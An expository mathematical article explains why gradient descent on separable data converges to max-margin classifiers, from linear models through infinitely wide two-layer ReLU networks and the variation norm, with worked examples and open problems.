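# Wide two-layer neural networks as max-margin classifiers, and what this implies for generalization

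## Separable data, margins and wide two-layer networks

A two-layer neural network adds up the outputs of many units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to it and multiplies the result by its own output weight. As a classifier, the network assigns a number $f(x)$ to each input $x$, and the sign of that number is the predicted label, either $+1$ or $-1$. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the labels in a set of $n$ examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$.

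Wide two-layer networks often have far more weights than training examples, so many different settings of the weights classify every training example correctly but give different predictions on other inputs. Yet networks trained with gradient-based methods tend to predict new examples well, even when the training objective doesn't penalize complicated solutions. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys the usual explanation, implicit bias, which is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

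For wide two-layer networks, mathematicians can describe this bias unusually precisely. Under certain conditions, training leads to a max-margin classifier, which is roughly one that gets its least certain training example right by the largest margin possible for a function of its size. There are several ways to measure a function's size, and how the network is trained determines which one applies.

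### Why the weights grow without bound

The product $u = y f(x)$ is positive exactly when the network classifies $x$ correctly, and it is large when the network does so confidently. The logistic loss on each example is $\log(1+e^{-u})$, and the exponential loss is $e^{-u}$. The two losses differ greatly for badly misclassified examples but are nearly equal when $u$ is large. At $u=5$, both are about 0.0067. Losses that shrink like $e^{-u}$ have an exponential tail, and the results on implicit bias depend only on this tail.

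The data are separable if some function in the class under study gives every training example the sign of its label, whether or not that label is true. They are noiseless if the labels are also correct. Training is in the interpolation regime once the model fits every training label. A misclassified example adds at least $\log 2$ to the total logistic loss, so a total below $\log 2$ means that the model fits every training label. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, use this threshold to mark the start of the regime.

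The simplest case is a linear classifier $f(x)=w\cdot x$ on data that some $w$ separates. Multiplying this $w$ by ten changes no prediction but makes every $y_i f(x_i)$ ten times larger, which lowers the loss. The loss can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite $w$ makes it zero. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves $w$ a small step against the gradient of the loss, never converges to a finite $w$. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof. The inner product of the gradient with any separating vector is a sum of strictly negative terms, so the gradient is nonzero at every finite $w$. But gradient descent with small enough steps drives the gradient to zero, which requires the length of $w$ to go to infinity.

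Least-squares regression, by contrast, has finite solutions, and gradient descent from the origin finds the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts this with separable classification, where the meaningful object is the asymptotic direction $w/\|w\|$. The direction alone determines every predicted label.

### The margin that gradient descent maximizes

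The margin of a classifier is the smallest value of $y_i f(x_i)$ over the training examples. Doubling $w$ doubles it, so a comparison between classifiers needs the normalized margin, which is the margin after division by the size of the function, or of its weights, in a stated norm. For a linear classifier and the Euclidean norm this is the distance from the separating plane to the nearest example. The max-margin classifier is the function of norm at most 1 with the largest margin:

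$$\max_{\|f\|\le 1}\ \min_i\ y_i f(x_i).$$

Rescaling turns this into the equivalent problem of finding the function of smallest norm with $y_i f(x_i)\ge 1$ for every $i$. When $f$ is linear and the norm is Euclidean, this is the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard classification method.

Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss arrives at the same classifier although neither the norm nor the margin appears in its objective. For any linearly separable dataset, any starting point and any small enough fixed step size,

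$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the support vector machine solution. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than $\log\log t$ in the exceptional ones. Hence $w(t)/\|w(t)\|$ converges to the max-margin direction.

The mechanism is easiest to see with the exponential loss, where each example pushes $w$ in the direction $y_i x_i$ with a force of $e^{-y_i w\cdot x_i}$. As $w$ grows, these forces become very unequal. An example with $y_i w\cdot x_i=10$ pushes about 22,000 times as hard as one with 20. In the limit, only the examples with the smallest margin, the support vectors, affect the direction of $w$, which becomes a combination of them with nonnegative coefficients. This is the first-order optimality condition (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, condition) of the support vector machine problem. Because that problem is convex,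 a point that meets the condition is the solution. For neural networks, the corresponding problem in the weights is not convex, so meeting the condition does not guarantee optimality.

The theorem also shows that convergence is slow. The loss falls like $1/t$, but the distance between the normalized weights and the max-margin direction falls only like $1/\log t$ for almost every dataset. The gap in the normalized margin also closes like $1/\log t$, so halving either error requires squaring the training time.

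Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, has a compact derivation of the first half of this. It uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent in which the steps become infinitely small, so that $w$ moves continuously with velocity $-\nabla L(w)$. Let the inputs have length at most 1, let $L$ be the average exponential loss, and let $\gamma$ be the largest normalized margin. The length of the gradient then lies between $\gamma L$ and $L$. Along the flow $dL/dt=-\|\nabla L\|^2$, so

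$$-L^2 \le \frac{dL}{dt} \le -\gamma^2L^2,$$

and integration squeezes $L$ between two multiples of $1/t$ once $t$ is large. No example can have a loss below $e^{-\|w\|}$, so a loss of order $1/t$ forces $\|w\|$ up to at least about $\log t$. The slow rate for the direction follows from the theorem's decomposition. A remainder of fixed length, set against a vector of length proportional to $\log t$, tilts it by an angle of order $1/\log t$.

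### Two points, solved exactly

Suppose there are two training examples and that, after multiplying each input by its label, the signed points are $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Any $w$ with two positive coordinates separates them. The total exponential loss is $L(w)=e^{-2w_1}+e^{-w_2}$, and gradient flow splits into two independent equations:

$$\dot w_1 = 2e^{-2w_1},\qquad \dot w_2=e^{-w_2}.$$

The first says that $e^{2w_1}$ grows at the constant rate 4, the second that $e^{w_2}$ grows at the constant rate 1. Starting from zero,

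$$w(t)=\left(\tfrac12\log(1+4t),\ \log(1+t)\right).$$

The max-margin direction is the direction of the shortest $w$ with $2w_1\ge1$ and $w_2\ge1$, which is $\hat w=(\tfrac12,1)$. This vector has $w_2/w_1=2$ and a normalized margin of $2/\sqrt5\approx0.894$.

| Time $t$ | Loss | $w_2/w_1$ | Normalized margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.653 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.29 | 0.791 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 1.54 | 0.839 |
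| 1,000,000 | 0.00000125 | 1.82 | 0.876 |
| limit | 0 | 2 | 0.894 |

The flow starts with a ratio of 0.5, because the longer point contributes more to the gradient at first. This direction is nearly 37 degrees from the correct one. By $t=100$ the error is 6.4 degrees. Training ten thousand times longer, to $t=10^6$, reduces it to about 2.3 degrees, and the ratio comes within one percent of 2 only at roughly $t=10^{60}$. Convergence is this slow because the remainder $w(t)-\hat w\log t$ tends to the constant vector $(\log 2, 0)$, which becomes small only relative to $\log t$.

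The example also shows that most of the turning happens early. Bao proves more generally that the direction of $w$ roughly aligns with the max-margin direction far sooner than the asymptotic rate suggests, but the proof guarantees alignment only to within a moderate error that depends on the margin of the data.

### What the linear theorem depends on

Even the max-margin classifier usually gets some unseen examples wrong. Because $\|w\|$ keeps growing, the loss on those examples grows like $\log t$, while the error rate may still be improving. Soudry and colleagues observed this pattern in a convolutional network, a deeper kind of network used for images, trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Their theorem does not cover that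 network, so the result illustrates the theorem but does not test it. Still, it is a reason not to stop training just because the validation loss starts to rise.

The Euclidean norm in the theorem comes from the algorithm. On the same kind of loss, coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time and underlies the boosting method AdaBoost, approaches the largest margin relative to the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute weights), provided the steps are small. Adam, a popular optimizer, divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, plus a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero. With $\epsilon=0$, Adam approaches the largest margin relative to the max norm (the largest absolute weight), but with $\epsilon>0$ it eventually approaches the largest Euclidean margin.

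Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how long Adam takes to move towards the best Euclidean margin. When $\epsilon$ is small, Adam first comes close to the best max-norm margin. If the two norms favour different classifiers, the number of further steps needed to reach a fixed better Euclidean margin grows polynomially in $1/\epsilon$ when the step size shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, and exponentially when it shrinks like $1/t$. The PyTorch library sets $\epsilon$ to $10^{-8}$ by default, so Adam's limit may be a bad guide to the classifier a practitioner gets.

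Losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the max-margin classifier, according to follow-up work that Soudry and colleagues report. Gradient descent can also differ from the usual support vector machine when the model has an intercept, so that $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$. If one treats $b$ as another weight, gradient descent minimizes $\|w\|^2+b^2$ under the margin constraints, whereas the usual support vector machine leaves $b$ out of the penalty.

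### The wide two-layer network

The network at issue uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero:

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m b_j\max(0,\ a_j\cdot x+c_j).$$

The width $m$ is the number of hidden neurons. The vectors $a_j$ and offsets $c_j$ are the weights of the hidden layer, and the numbers $b_j$ are the weights of the output layer. Multiplying all the weights by $\lambda>0$ multiplies the output by $\lambda^2$, so the network is homogeneous of degree 2. Lyu and Li define the normalized margin of such a network as its margin divided by the squared Euclidean norm of all its weights. As in the linear case, if the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights keeps lowering the loss, so only the direction of the weights can converge.

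In a two-layer network, a direction in weight space is no longer the same thing as a classifier, because many settings of the weights give the same function. A small weight norm also has no obvious translation into a property of the function, and Soudry and colleagues had already noted that this translation is unclear for general networks.

*Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (Bach and Chizat, 2021) explains why letting $m$ grow helps. The output is an average over neurons, so it depends only on how the neurons are distributed, and for very large $m$ we can replace the list of neurons with a probability distribution over possible neurons. The output is linear in this distribution, which makes the loss a convex function of it, even though the loss is not convex in the individual weights. As training moves the neurons, the distribution evolves.

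This picture, called the mean-field limit, requires the prefactor $1/m$. The prefactor also shrinks each neuron's gradient, so the step size has to grow in proportion to $m$ to keep the neurons moving at a rate that does not vanish as $m$ grows. With a larger prefactor such as $1/\sqrt m$ and random initial weights whose contributions cancel on average, a wide network can fit its data while each neuron moves very little. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls this lazy training. The network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation around the initial weights. Large initial weights can have the same effect at any width, provided the initial output stays small.

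Width also makes training data easy to separate. Chizat and Bach (2020) note in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* that as long as no two training inputs coincide, ReLU neurons can be combined to fit any labels, including false ones. Fitting the training data is therefore little evidence that a wide network will do well on new inputs, and any explanation of how well it generalizes has to depend on which of the fitting functions training produces.

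### Three ways of training, three max-margin problems

The classifier this architecture converges to depends on how it is trained. When both layers are trained with the $1/m$ scaling, the neurons move, and if the gradient flow converges in direction, the limit is the max-margin classifier for the variation norm. This norm measures the total weight needed to write a function as a combination of neurons, so it favours functions made from few of them. When the hidden layer is drawn at random and frozen, and only the output layer is trained, the wide limit is a support vector machine with a kernel norm, which favours smooth functions that spread their weight over many neurons. When both layers are trained lazily, the network approaches the max-margin classifier for a different kernel, the tangent kernel, which is built from the network's gradients at its initial weights.

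With the logistic loss, the lazy outcome may be only temporary, because the weights must keep growing and enough growth moves the network away from its starting point. In a two-dimensional simulation with large initial weights and a small initial step size, Chizat and Bach saw the classifier approach the tangent-kernel solution first and the variation-norm solution later.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

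Only theorems on infinitely wide networks identify the limit of training exactly as a max-margin function in the variation norm. These theorems assume that the training flow converges in direction, and they don't bound the number of neurons or the training time needed to get close to the limit. Chizat and Bach's main theorem also requires a differentiable neuron, such as the squared ReLU, and their extension to the ordinary ReLU needs an assumption they call arguably too strong.

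Results are firmer when the hidden layer is fixed. The network's output is then linear in the trained weights, so the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies directly, and explicit convergence rates are available. Work on lazy training shows when a network with two trainable layers reduces to a similar linear method, and for how much of training.

Weaker guarantees hold for networks of finite width. Lyu and Li prove that every limiting direction of the weights is a KKT point of the max-margin problem in weight space. Vardi stresses that this guarantee can be weak, since a KKT point of this problem need not even be a local optimum. Finite-time analyses address the separate concern that a limit reached only after $10^{60}$ steps does not describe any network trained in practice.

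Statistical bounds use a large margin to set an upper limit on the error rate for new examples. They are the only mathematical link between the optimization results and generalization, and they require assumptions about where the data come from. Correct labels matter for these bounds but not for the optimization theorems, which hold for any labels the network can fit. Even a valid bound can be far above the actual error rate.

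Experiments can test whether a network with, say, 1,000 hidden neurons behaves as the infinite-width theory predicts, and whether training both layers instead of one changes test error as predicted. Because experiments use particular data and finitely many training steps, they cannot confirm a limit, but they can show that a theorem's assumptions are stricter than necessary in practice.

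## Theorems on training both layers of an infinitely wide network

For a network of finite width, Lyu and Li proved only that the direction of the weights approaches KKT points, which may have a poor margin. Chizat and Bach proved that an infinitely wide network reaches the largest possible margin, provided that training converges to a direction. Their proof depends on describing the network by the distribution of its neurons instead of a list of weights.

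### A network as a distribution of neurons

Let $w=(a,c,b)$ stand for all the weights of one neuron, and let

$$\phi(w,x)=b\max(0,\ a\cdot x+c)$$

be what that neuron contributes to the output. A network of width $m$ is the average of $\phi(w_1,x),\dots,\phi(w_m,x)$. Only the distribution of the neurons matters for this average, and *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) treats forgetting their order as the key modelling step. If $\mu$ is the distribution that puts mass $1/m$ at each point $w_j$ of weight space, the output is

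$$f(x)=\int \phi(w,x)\,d\mu(w).$$

With infinitely many neurons, the formula stays the same, but $\mu$ can have a smooth density. The formula is linear in $\mu$, which makes the loss convex in $\mu$. Bach and Chizat note that this requires a single hidden layer, because with more layers the neurons share parameters and the output no longer splits into separate contributions.

### How training moves the distribution

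Let $u_i=y_if(x_i)$. Chizat and Bach follow the gradient of minus the logarithm of the loss, which for the exponential loss is

$$S(u)=-\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-u_i}\Big).$$

Taking the logarithm divides the gradient of the loss by the loss, so training follows the same path at a different speed. $S$ lies between the smallest $u_i$ and that value plus $\log n$. For a thousand examples the gap is at most 6.9, which becomes negligible as the outputs grow, so $S$ is a smooth approximation of the margin.

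The derivative of $S$ with respect to $u_i$ is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{-u_i}}{\sum_k e^{-u_k}}.$$

These example weights are positive, add up to one and are largest for the examples with the smallest margins. For the logistic loss the formula differs slightly, but the difference vanishes as the outputs grow. Every neuron then moves uphill on the same function,

$$J(w)=\sum_{i=1}^n p_i\,y_i\,\phi(w,x_i),\qquad \dot w=\nabla J(w).$$

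$J(w)$ is large when a neuron with weights $w$ agrees with the labels of the examples that currently have the most weight. Neurons affect one another only through $p$.

For a distribution, the corresponding equation is $\partial_t\mu=-\operatorname{div}(\mu\nabla J)$, which describes mass moving along the velocity field $\nabla J$. This is a Wasserstein gradient flow, meaning steepest ascent with respect to the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance the neurons must move to turn one distribution into the other. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* notes that for a finite network, this flow is ordinary gradient flow on the weights with time running $m$ times as fast.

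Suppose the distribution of a network's initial neurons approaches $\mu_0$ as its width grows. Chizat and Bach prove that, for smooth neurons and over any bounded time interval, the network's training path then approaches the flow that starts from $\mu_0$. They need a separate argument for the end of training, because the available error estimates grow exponentially with training time and the margin reaches its maximum only as time goes to infinity.

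### The same flow on a sphere

We can write a neuron's weight vector as $w=r\theta$, where $r$ is its length and $\theta$ is a point on the unit sphere. Homogeneity of degree 2 gives $\phi(r\theta,x)=r^2\phi(\theta,x)$, so the neuron has the same effect as a mass of $r^2$ at $\theta$. Projecting every neuron this way gives a measure $\nu$ on the sphere, with a mass of $r_j^2/m$ at each $\theta_j$. Its total mass is the average squared length of the weight vectors. Lyu and Li divide the margin by $m$ times this total mass.

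In these coordinates, the equation $\dot w=\nabla J(w)$ becomes

$$\dot r=2rJ(\theta),\qquad \dot\theta=\nabla_\theta J(\theta),$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient along the sphere. It follows that $r^2$ grows at the relative rate $4J(\theta)$, and the measure obeys

$$\partial_t\nu=-\operatorname{div}(\nu\nabla_\theta J)+4J\nu.$$

The first term moves neurons towards directions with larger $J$. The second makes mass grow where $J$ is positive and shrink where $J$ is negative, in proportion to the mass already there.

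A single ReLU neuron shows where this multiplicative growth comes from. The gradient with respect to the output weight $b$ is proportional to the length of the hidden vector $(a,c)$, and the gradient with respect to $(a,c)$ is proportional to $b$, so a larger neuron grows faster. If the hidden layer is frozen, $b$ grows at a rate that doesn't depend on its size.

Dividing $\nu$ by its total mass gives the normalized measure $\bar\nu$. This measure represents the network's output divided by a positive number, with the same predicted labels. It can converge even though the total mass of $\nu$ goes to infinity.

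### The variation norm and its max-margin problem

Many measures on the sphere represent the same function. The variation norm of $f$ is the smallest total mass among them:

$$\|f\|_{\mathcal F_1}=\inf\Big\{\nu(\mathbb S):\ f(x)=\int_{\mathbb S}\phi(\theta,x)\,d\nu(\theta),\ \nu\ge0\Big\}.$$

Nonnegative measures are enough because changing the sign of $b$ changes the sign of a neuron's output.

A neuron with $a=1$, $b=1$ and $c=0$ represents the function $\max(0,x)$ of one variable, and its squared weights sum to $a^2+b^2=2$. A neuron with $a=2$, $b=\tfrac12$ and $c=0$ represents the same function, but its squared weights sum to 4.25. The sum is smallest when the length of the hidden vector equals $|b|$, and it is then twice the product of the two. If all hidden vectors have length 1, the norm is therefore twice the smallest possible sum of absolute output weights. Chizat and Bach prove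 this equivalence with the more common definition of the norm, which leaves out the factor 2. The same calculation shows that in a wide enough ReLU network, weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, amounts to a penalty on the variation norm.

The max-margin problem for this norm is

$$\gamma_1=\max_{\|f\|_{\mathcal F_1}\le1}\ \min_i\ y_if(x_i)
=\max_{\bar\nu}\ \min_i\ y_i\int_{\mathbb S}\phi(\theta,x_i)\,d\bar\nu(\theta),$$

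where $\bar\nu$ ranges over probability measures on the sphere. The constraint set is convex and the smallest of several linear functions is concave, so every local optimum is a global one.

The norm favours few neurons for the same reason that an L1 penalty favours few nonzero coefficients. The margin depends only on the $n$ numbers $y_if(x_i)$. Each neuron supplies a vector of $n$ such numbers, and a probability measure over neurons averages these vectors. The best average lies on the boundary of the set of all possible averages, since otherwise one could raise all $n$ numbers at once. By Carathéodory's theorem, a mixture of at most $n$ neurons can produce any point on this boundary. So some max-margin function needs no more neurons than there are training examples, however wide the network is.

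Those neurons are hard to find because the search covers every direction on a high-dimensional sphere. Bach and Chizat know of no finite-dimensional convex method that finds them efficiently, whereas the corresponding kernel problem reduces to a convex problem with $n$ unknowns. A proof that gradient descent solves the variation-norm problem would therefore also be interesting as a result about algorithms, but it would not show that the method is efficient unless it also bounded the running time.

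### Assumptions and conclusion of the theorem

Chizat and Bach assume the following.

- The loss has an exponential tail. It also has a well-behaved gradient, and its slope stays away from zero on misclassified examples. It need not be convex.
- The neuron function $\phi$ is homogeneous of degree 2 in its weights and balanced, meaning that for every neuron on the sphere there is another with exactly the opposite output.
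- At each training input, $\phi$ is differentiable in the weights, and its gradient changes at a bounded rate. It also satisfies a mild regularity condition, subanalyticity, which holds for anything built from pieces of polynomials.
- The $n$ functions $\phi(\cdot,x_i)$ are linearly independent. This is equivalent to being able to fit any labels on the training inputs. It holds for ReLU and squared ReLU neurons if no two inputs coincide.
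- The starting distribution has neurons in all directions, so that every open patch of the sphere has some mass. Gaussian initial weights satisfy this.
- As training time goes to infinity, the example weights $p(t)$ converge, and so does the normalized measure $\bar\nu_t$, in the sense that the average of any continuous function over it converges.

Under these assumptions, the limit of $\bar\nu_t$ solves the variation-norm max-margin problem.

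That training eventually fits the data is a consequence of the proof, not an assumption, whereas Lyu and Li's analysis begins once the network already classifies every example correctly.

The corollary for finite networks states that

$$\lim_{m,t\to\infty}\ \min_i\ y_i\int_{\mathbb S}\phi(\theta,x_i)\,d\bar\nu_{m,t}(\theta)=\gamma_1.$$

The order of the two limits doesn't matter, so width and training time need not grow in any particular proportion. Chizat and Bach prove this using a smoothed version of the normalized margin. Once the total mass is large, the smoothed margin can later fall by at most an amount inversely proportional to the mass, so a wide network whose margin has come close to $\gamma_1$ stays close. The corollary doesn't quantify how wide the network must be or how long it must train.

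### Why the limit has the largest margin

Suppose that $p(t)$ has converged to some $p$ and that $J$ has converged too. Linear independence means that $J$ isn't zero everywhere, and balance means that it takes both positive and negative values. Let $M>0$ be the largest value of $J$ on the sphere.

The argument starts with the region of the sphere where $J$ is at least $M-v$ for some small $v$. Because $\phi$ is regular enough, one can choose $v$ so that the slope of $J$ is nonzero everywhere on the edge of this region. Neurons move uphill, so late in training they can enter the region but not leave it. The region contains some mass from the start, and this mass eventually grows at a relative rate of at least $4(M-2v)$, where the extra $v$ allows for the remaining changes in $J$. The mass in directions where $J$ is below $M-4v$ grows at a relative rate of at most $4(M-3v)$, so its share of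 the total shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-4vt}$. This works for arbitrarily small $v$, so in the limit all the mass is where $J$ equals $M$.

The example weights concentrate on the support vectors, as in the linear case. Each $u_i$ is the total mass times the normalized output $y_i\int\phi(\theta,x_i)\,d\bar\nu$. Since the mass grows without bound, the weight tends to zero on every example except those with the smallest normalized output.

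These two facts are enough to prove optimality. For any function $f$ that a probability measure $\nu$ on the sphere represents,

$$\min_i y_if(x_i)\ \le\ \sum_i p_i\,y_if(x_i)\ =\ \int_{\mathbb S}J\,d\nu\ \le\ M.$$

The first inequality holds because a minimum can't exceed a weighted average, and the second because $M$ is the largest value of $J$. Both are equalities for the limit of training, because the example weights lie only on the examples with the smallest margin and the neurons lie only where $J=M$. The limit therefore has margin $M$, and no function of norm at most 1 has a larger margin, so $M=\gamma_1$.

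The argument can also be read as a two-player game. One player chooses a neuron $\theta$, the other chooses an example $i$, and the first receives $y_i\phi(\theta,x_i)$ from the second. The limiting $\bar\nu$ and $p$ are optimal mixed strategies for the two players, and $\gamma_1$ is the value of the game.

Bach and Chizat use the same growth mechanism for losses that have a minimizer, such as the square loss. The risk with these losses is that training stops at a bad stationary point, where $J=0$ wherever there are neurons but $J$ may be positive in some direction that contains none. If neurons start out in every direction, there is always a little mass in that direction, and it would grow exponentially, which contradicts convergence. So if the flow converges, it converges to a global minimum. The theorem does not apply to the logistic loss on separable data, because the weights never converge.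 In that case the growth actually occurs, and it selects the max-margin function.

Bach and Chizat illustrated the square-loss theorem with data generated by a ReLU network with four neurons. Networks with 100 and 1,000 neurons recovered all four directions, and one with 20 neurons also reached the optimum. A network with five neurons could get stuck, although five are more than enough to represent the target. The theory doesn't explain why 20 neurons were enough.

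### Why the starting directions matter

In the linear case, gradient descent reaches the same direction from every starting point, but in wide networks the result can depend on the starting point. If all the neurons start with identical weights, they receive identical gradients and remain identical, so the network behaves like a single neuron. The output $b\max(0,a\cdot x+c)$ of a single ReLU neuron never takes both signs, so such a network can't fit a dataset that contains both labels.

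Starting with neurons in every direction avoids this. If $\phi$ is smooth, the neurons continue to cover every direction, because those that start at different points never merge in finite time and their movement deforms the sphere without leaving gaps. The proof then needs only some mass near the maximum of $J$, however little, because that mass grows exponentially.

This is also where infinite width is hardest to replace. A finite network has neurons in finitely many directions, and a small region on a high-dimensional sphere may contain none of them. The number of neurons needed depends on the size of that region and on how many neurons move into it during training, and the proof does not bound either quantity.

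### Two neurons and one training example

The difference between training both layers and training only the output layer already appears with two neurons and one training example. Suppose the neurons' directions are fixed and their outputs on the example, multiplied by the label, are 2 and 1. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the total weights on the two neurons, so $u=2q_1+q_2$. With one example, $p=1$ throughout, and $J$ is 2 at the first neuron and 1 at the second.

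If both layers contribute to a neuron's size, then $q_j$ is proportional to $r_j^2$ and grows at the relative rate $4J$. Starting from $q_1=q_2=1$,

$$q_1(t)=e^{8t},\qquad q_2(t)=e^{4t}.$$

| Time $t$ | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | Share of the weaker neuron | Margin divided by $q_1+q_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.500 |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 27% | 1.731 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 7.4 | 12% | 1.881 |
| 1 | 2,981 | 55 | 1.8% | 1.982 |
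| limit | ∞ | ∞ | 0% | 2 |

Both neurons keep growing, but the weaker one's share of the total weight tends to zero. This limit is the L1 solution because, with $q_1+q_2=1$, $2q_1+q_2$ reaches its maximum of 2 only when all the weight is on the first neuron.

If only the output weights train, starting from zero, each grows at a constant speed proportional to its neuron's output. Up to a common factor,

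$$q_1(t)=2t,\qquad q_2(t)=t,$$

and the ratio stays at 2:1 forever. This is the L2 solution. Among weights with $q_1^2+q_2^2=1$, the direction $(2,1)$ gives the largest value of $2q_1+q_2$, namely $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, while putting everything on the first neuron gives 2. Measured by the L1 norm, the 2:1 mixture has a margin of only $5/3$.

Time in this example is measured along the flow on the logarithm of the loss. Relative to the decrease in the loss itself, the selection can be extremely slow. The formulas give $q_2=\sqrt{q_1}$, so when the stronger neuron has a weight of 100, the weaker one still has 10, and the loss is already $e^{-210}$, or about $10^{-91}$. With smaller starting weights, the selection happens at a much higher loss. If both weights start at $q_1=q_2=0.01$, the weaker neuron is at 0.1 when the stronger one reaches 1, and the loss is still 0.12.

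When many neurons have fixed directions, training only their sizes leads to the largest L1 margin those directions allow. This margin approaches $\gamma_1$ as the directions fill the sphere, but in high dimensions that takes far too many neurons. Chizat and Bach cite exponential lower bounds for a similar problem. In their view, the case where the directions can also move is harder to analyse but much more relevant.

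### Squared ReLU and ordinary ReLU

The theorem applies in full to squared ReLU neurons, but in a particular form. Chizat and Bach write such a neuron as

$$\phi(w,x)=\varepsilon\max(0,\ a\cdot x+c)^2,\qquad \varepsilon\in\{-1,+1\}.$$

The sign $\varepsilon$ stays fixed during training, and the hidden weights $(a,c)$ set the neuron's size. These neurons can represent the same functions as squared ReLU neurons with free output weights, but they train differently. With a free output weight, the neuron would be homogeneous of degree 3, which the theorem doesn't cover. So in the leading example with a complete proof, training changes only the hidden layer, and the output weights are fixed signs.

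An ordinary ReLU neuron with free output weight has the right degree but isn't smooth. Its gradient jumps wherever $a\cdot x_i+c=0$ for some training input $x_i$, and also at $a=0,\ c=0$. Chizat and Bach handle the problem at $a=0,\ c=0$ by choosing initial weights so that each neuron's hidden vector $(a,c)$ has length $|b|$. Gradient flow preserves this balance because the squared sizes of the two layers grow at the same rate, and a neuron that starts away from zero never reaches that point.

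To deal with the jumps at the training inputs, they replace the finite training set with a continuous distribution of inputs. The classes must then lie a positive distance apart. One could obtain such a distribution from a real training set by averaging over small random perturbations of each input, but the theorem doesn't cover training on the finite set itself.

Even then they need more than the two convergence assumptions. $J$ has to converge together with its gradient, and the limit has to satisfy the Morse–Sard property, which ensures that the proof can choose regions whose edges have a nonzero slope. The gradient requirement is more troublesome. It fails if the example weights end up on finitely many inputs, as they do in an ordinary support vector machine, because the limiting $J$ then has kinks. Chizat and Bach describe this version as a first step.

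Without smoothness, training can fail in ReLU networks with small initial weights. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (2024) gives a dataset on which gradient flow ends at a spurious stationary point and fails to fit the training data, even with infinitely many neurons and unlimited time. The proof for the smooth case rules this out because neurons never merge, so they continue to cover all directions. When gradients are discontinuous, neurons from many starting directions can collapse onto the same one in finite time. The example doesn't contradict Chizat and Bach's ReLU theorem, which has extra assumptions, but it shows that starting with neurons in every direction isn't enough by itself to prevent this failure.

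### Extensions since 2020

The argument needs exact homogeneity to turn a neuron's length into mass on a sphere. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) does not require it for its results on global minimization. These results cover sigmoid and tanh neurons, as well as GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of the ReLU that are common in current models. They also cover a single softmax attention layer, a component of language models, with width measured by the number of attention heads.

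For every distribution that isn't a global minimizer, the proof constructs an escape region, a set of weights in which neurons keep growing as long as the distribution stays nearby. Since the initial neurons cover the whole weight space, some of them lie in this region, and their growth rules out convergence to that distribution. The logistic loss has no minimizer on separable data, so where this result applies, the distribution of neurons can't converge. The result doesn't identify the learned classifier, and without homogeneity there is no obvious variation norm in which to measure a margin.

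Wang (2026), in *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, extends the max-margin result to weighted losses, with the aim of choosing between two medical treatments. Each patient's label is the treatment they received, and the weight $\eta_i$ is their outcome divided by the probability of receiving that treatment. Wang concludes that if the normalized predictions of the unpenalized network converge, the limit is again the separating function with the smallest variation norm.

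The theorem still holds with the weights $\eta_i$ because multiplying $e^{-u_i}$ by $\eta_i$ is the same as subtracting $\log\eta_i$ from $u_i$, and a constant shift becomes irrelevant as $u_i$ goes to infinity. This is a problem for this application, because the sizes of the outcomes have no influence on the limiting classifier as long as they are all positive. In a randomized trial, the labels are also coin flips, so a network that fits all of them has learned the randomization. Wang's proposed estimators avoid this limit by including penalties that keep the network's weights finite.

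### The convergence assumption

For smooth neurons, the main remaining gap is the assumption that $p(t)$ and $\bar\nu_t$ converge. Probability measures on a sphere form a compact space, so $\bar\nu_t$ always has at least one limit point, and the assumption is that it has only one. Without this assumption, $J$ could keep changing slowly, and its maximum could move before enough mass had built up at the old location.

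For finite networks, Ji and Telgarsky closed this gap in 2020 by proving that the weights of a broad class of homogeneous networks converge in direction. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) cites this result alongside Chizat and Bach's. But the time to converge could grow without limit as the network gets wider, so convergence at every finite width doesn't imply convergence of the infinite-width flow.

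Recent work still assumes convergence. Wang assumes it for the max-margin result, and Petit and colleagues write that in their setting the existence of a limit "remains an assumption". They mention an abstract theorem that gives conditions for Wasserstein gradient flows to approach the set of stationary points, but its application to neural networks is also open. AI systems proved many open conjectures in 2026, but the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of AI-written manuscripts, has no title about training wide networks among its 40 groups of theoretical computer science results. This is weak evidence that the convergence problem is still open, since the problem belongs at least as much to mathematical analysis.

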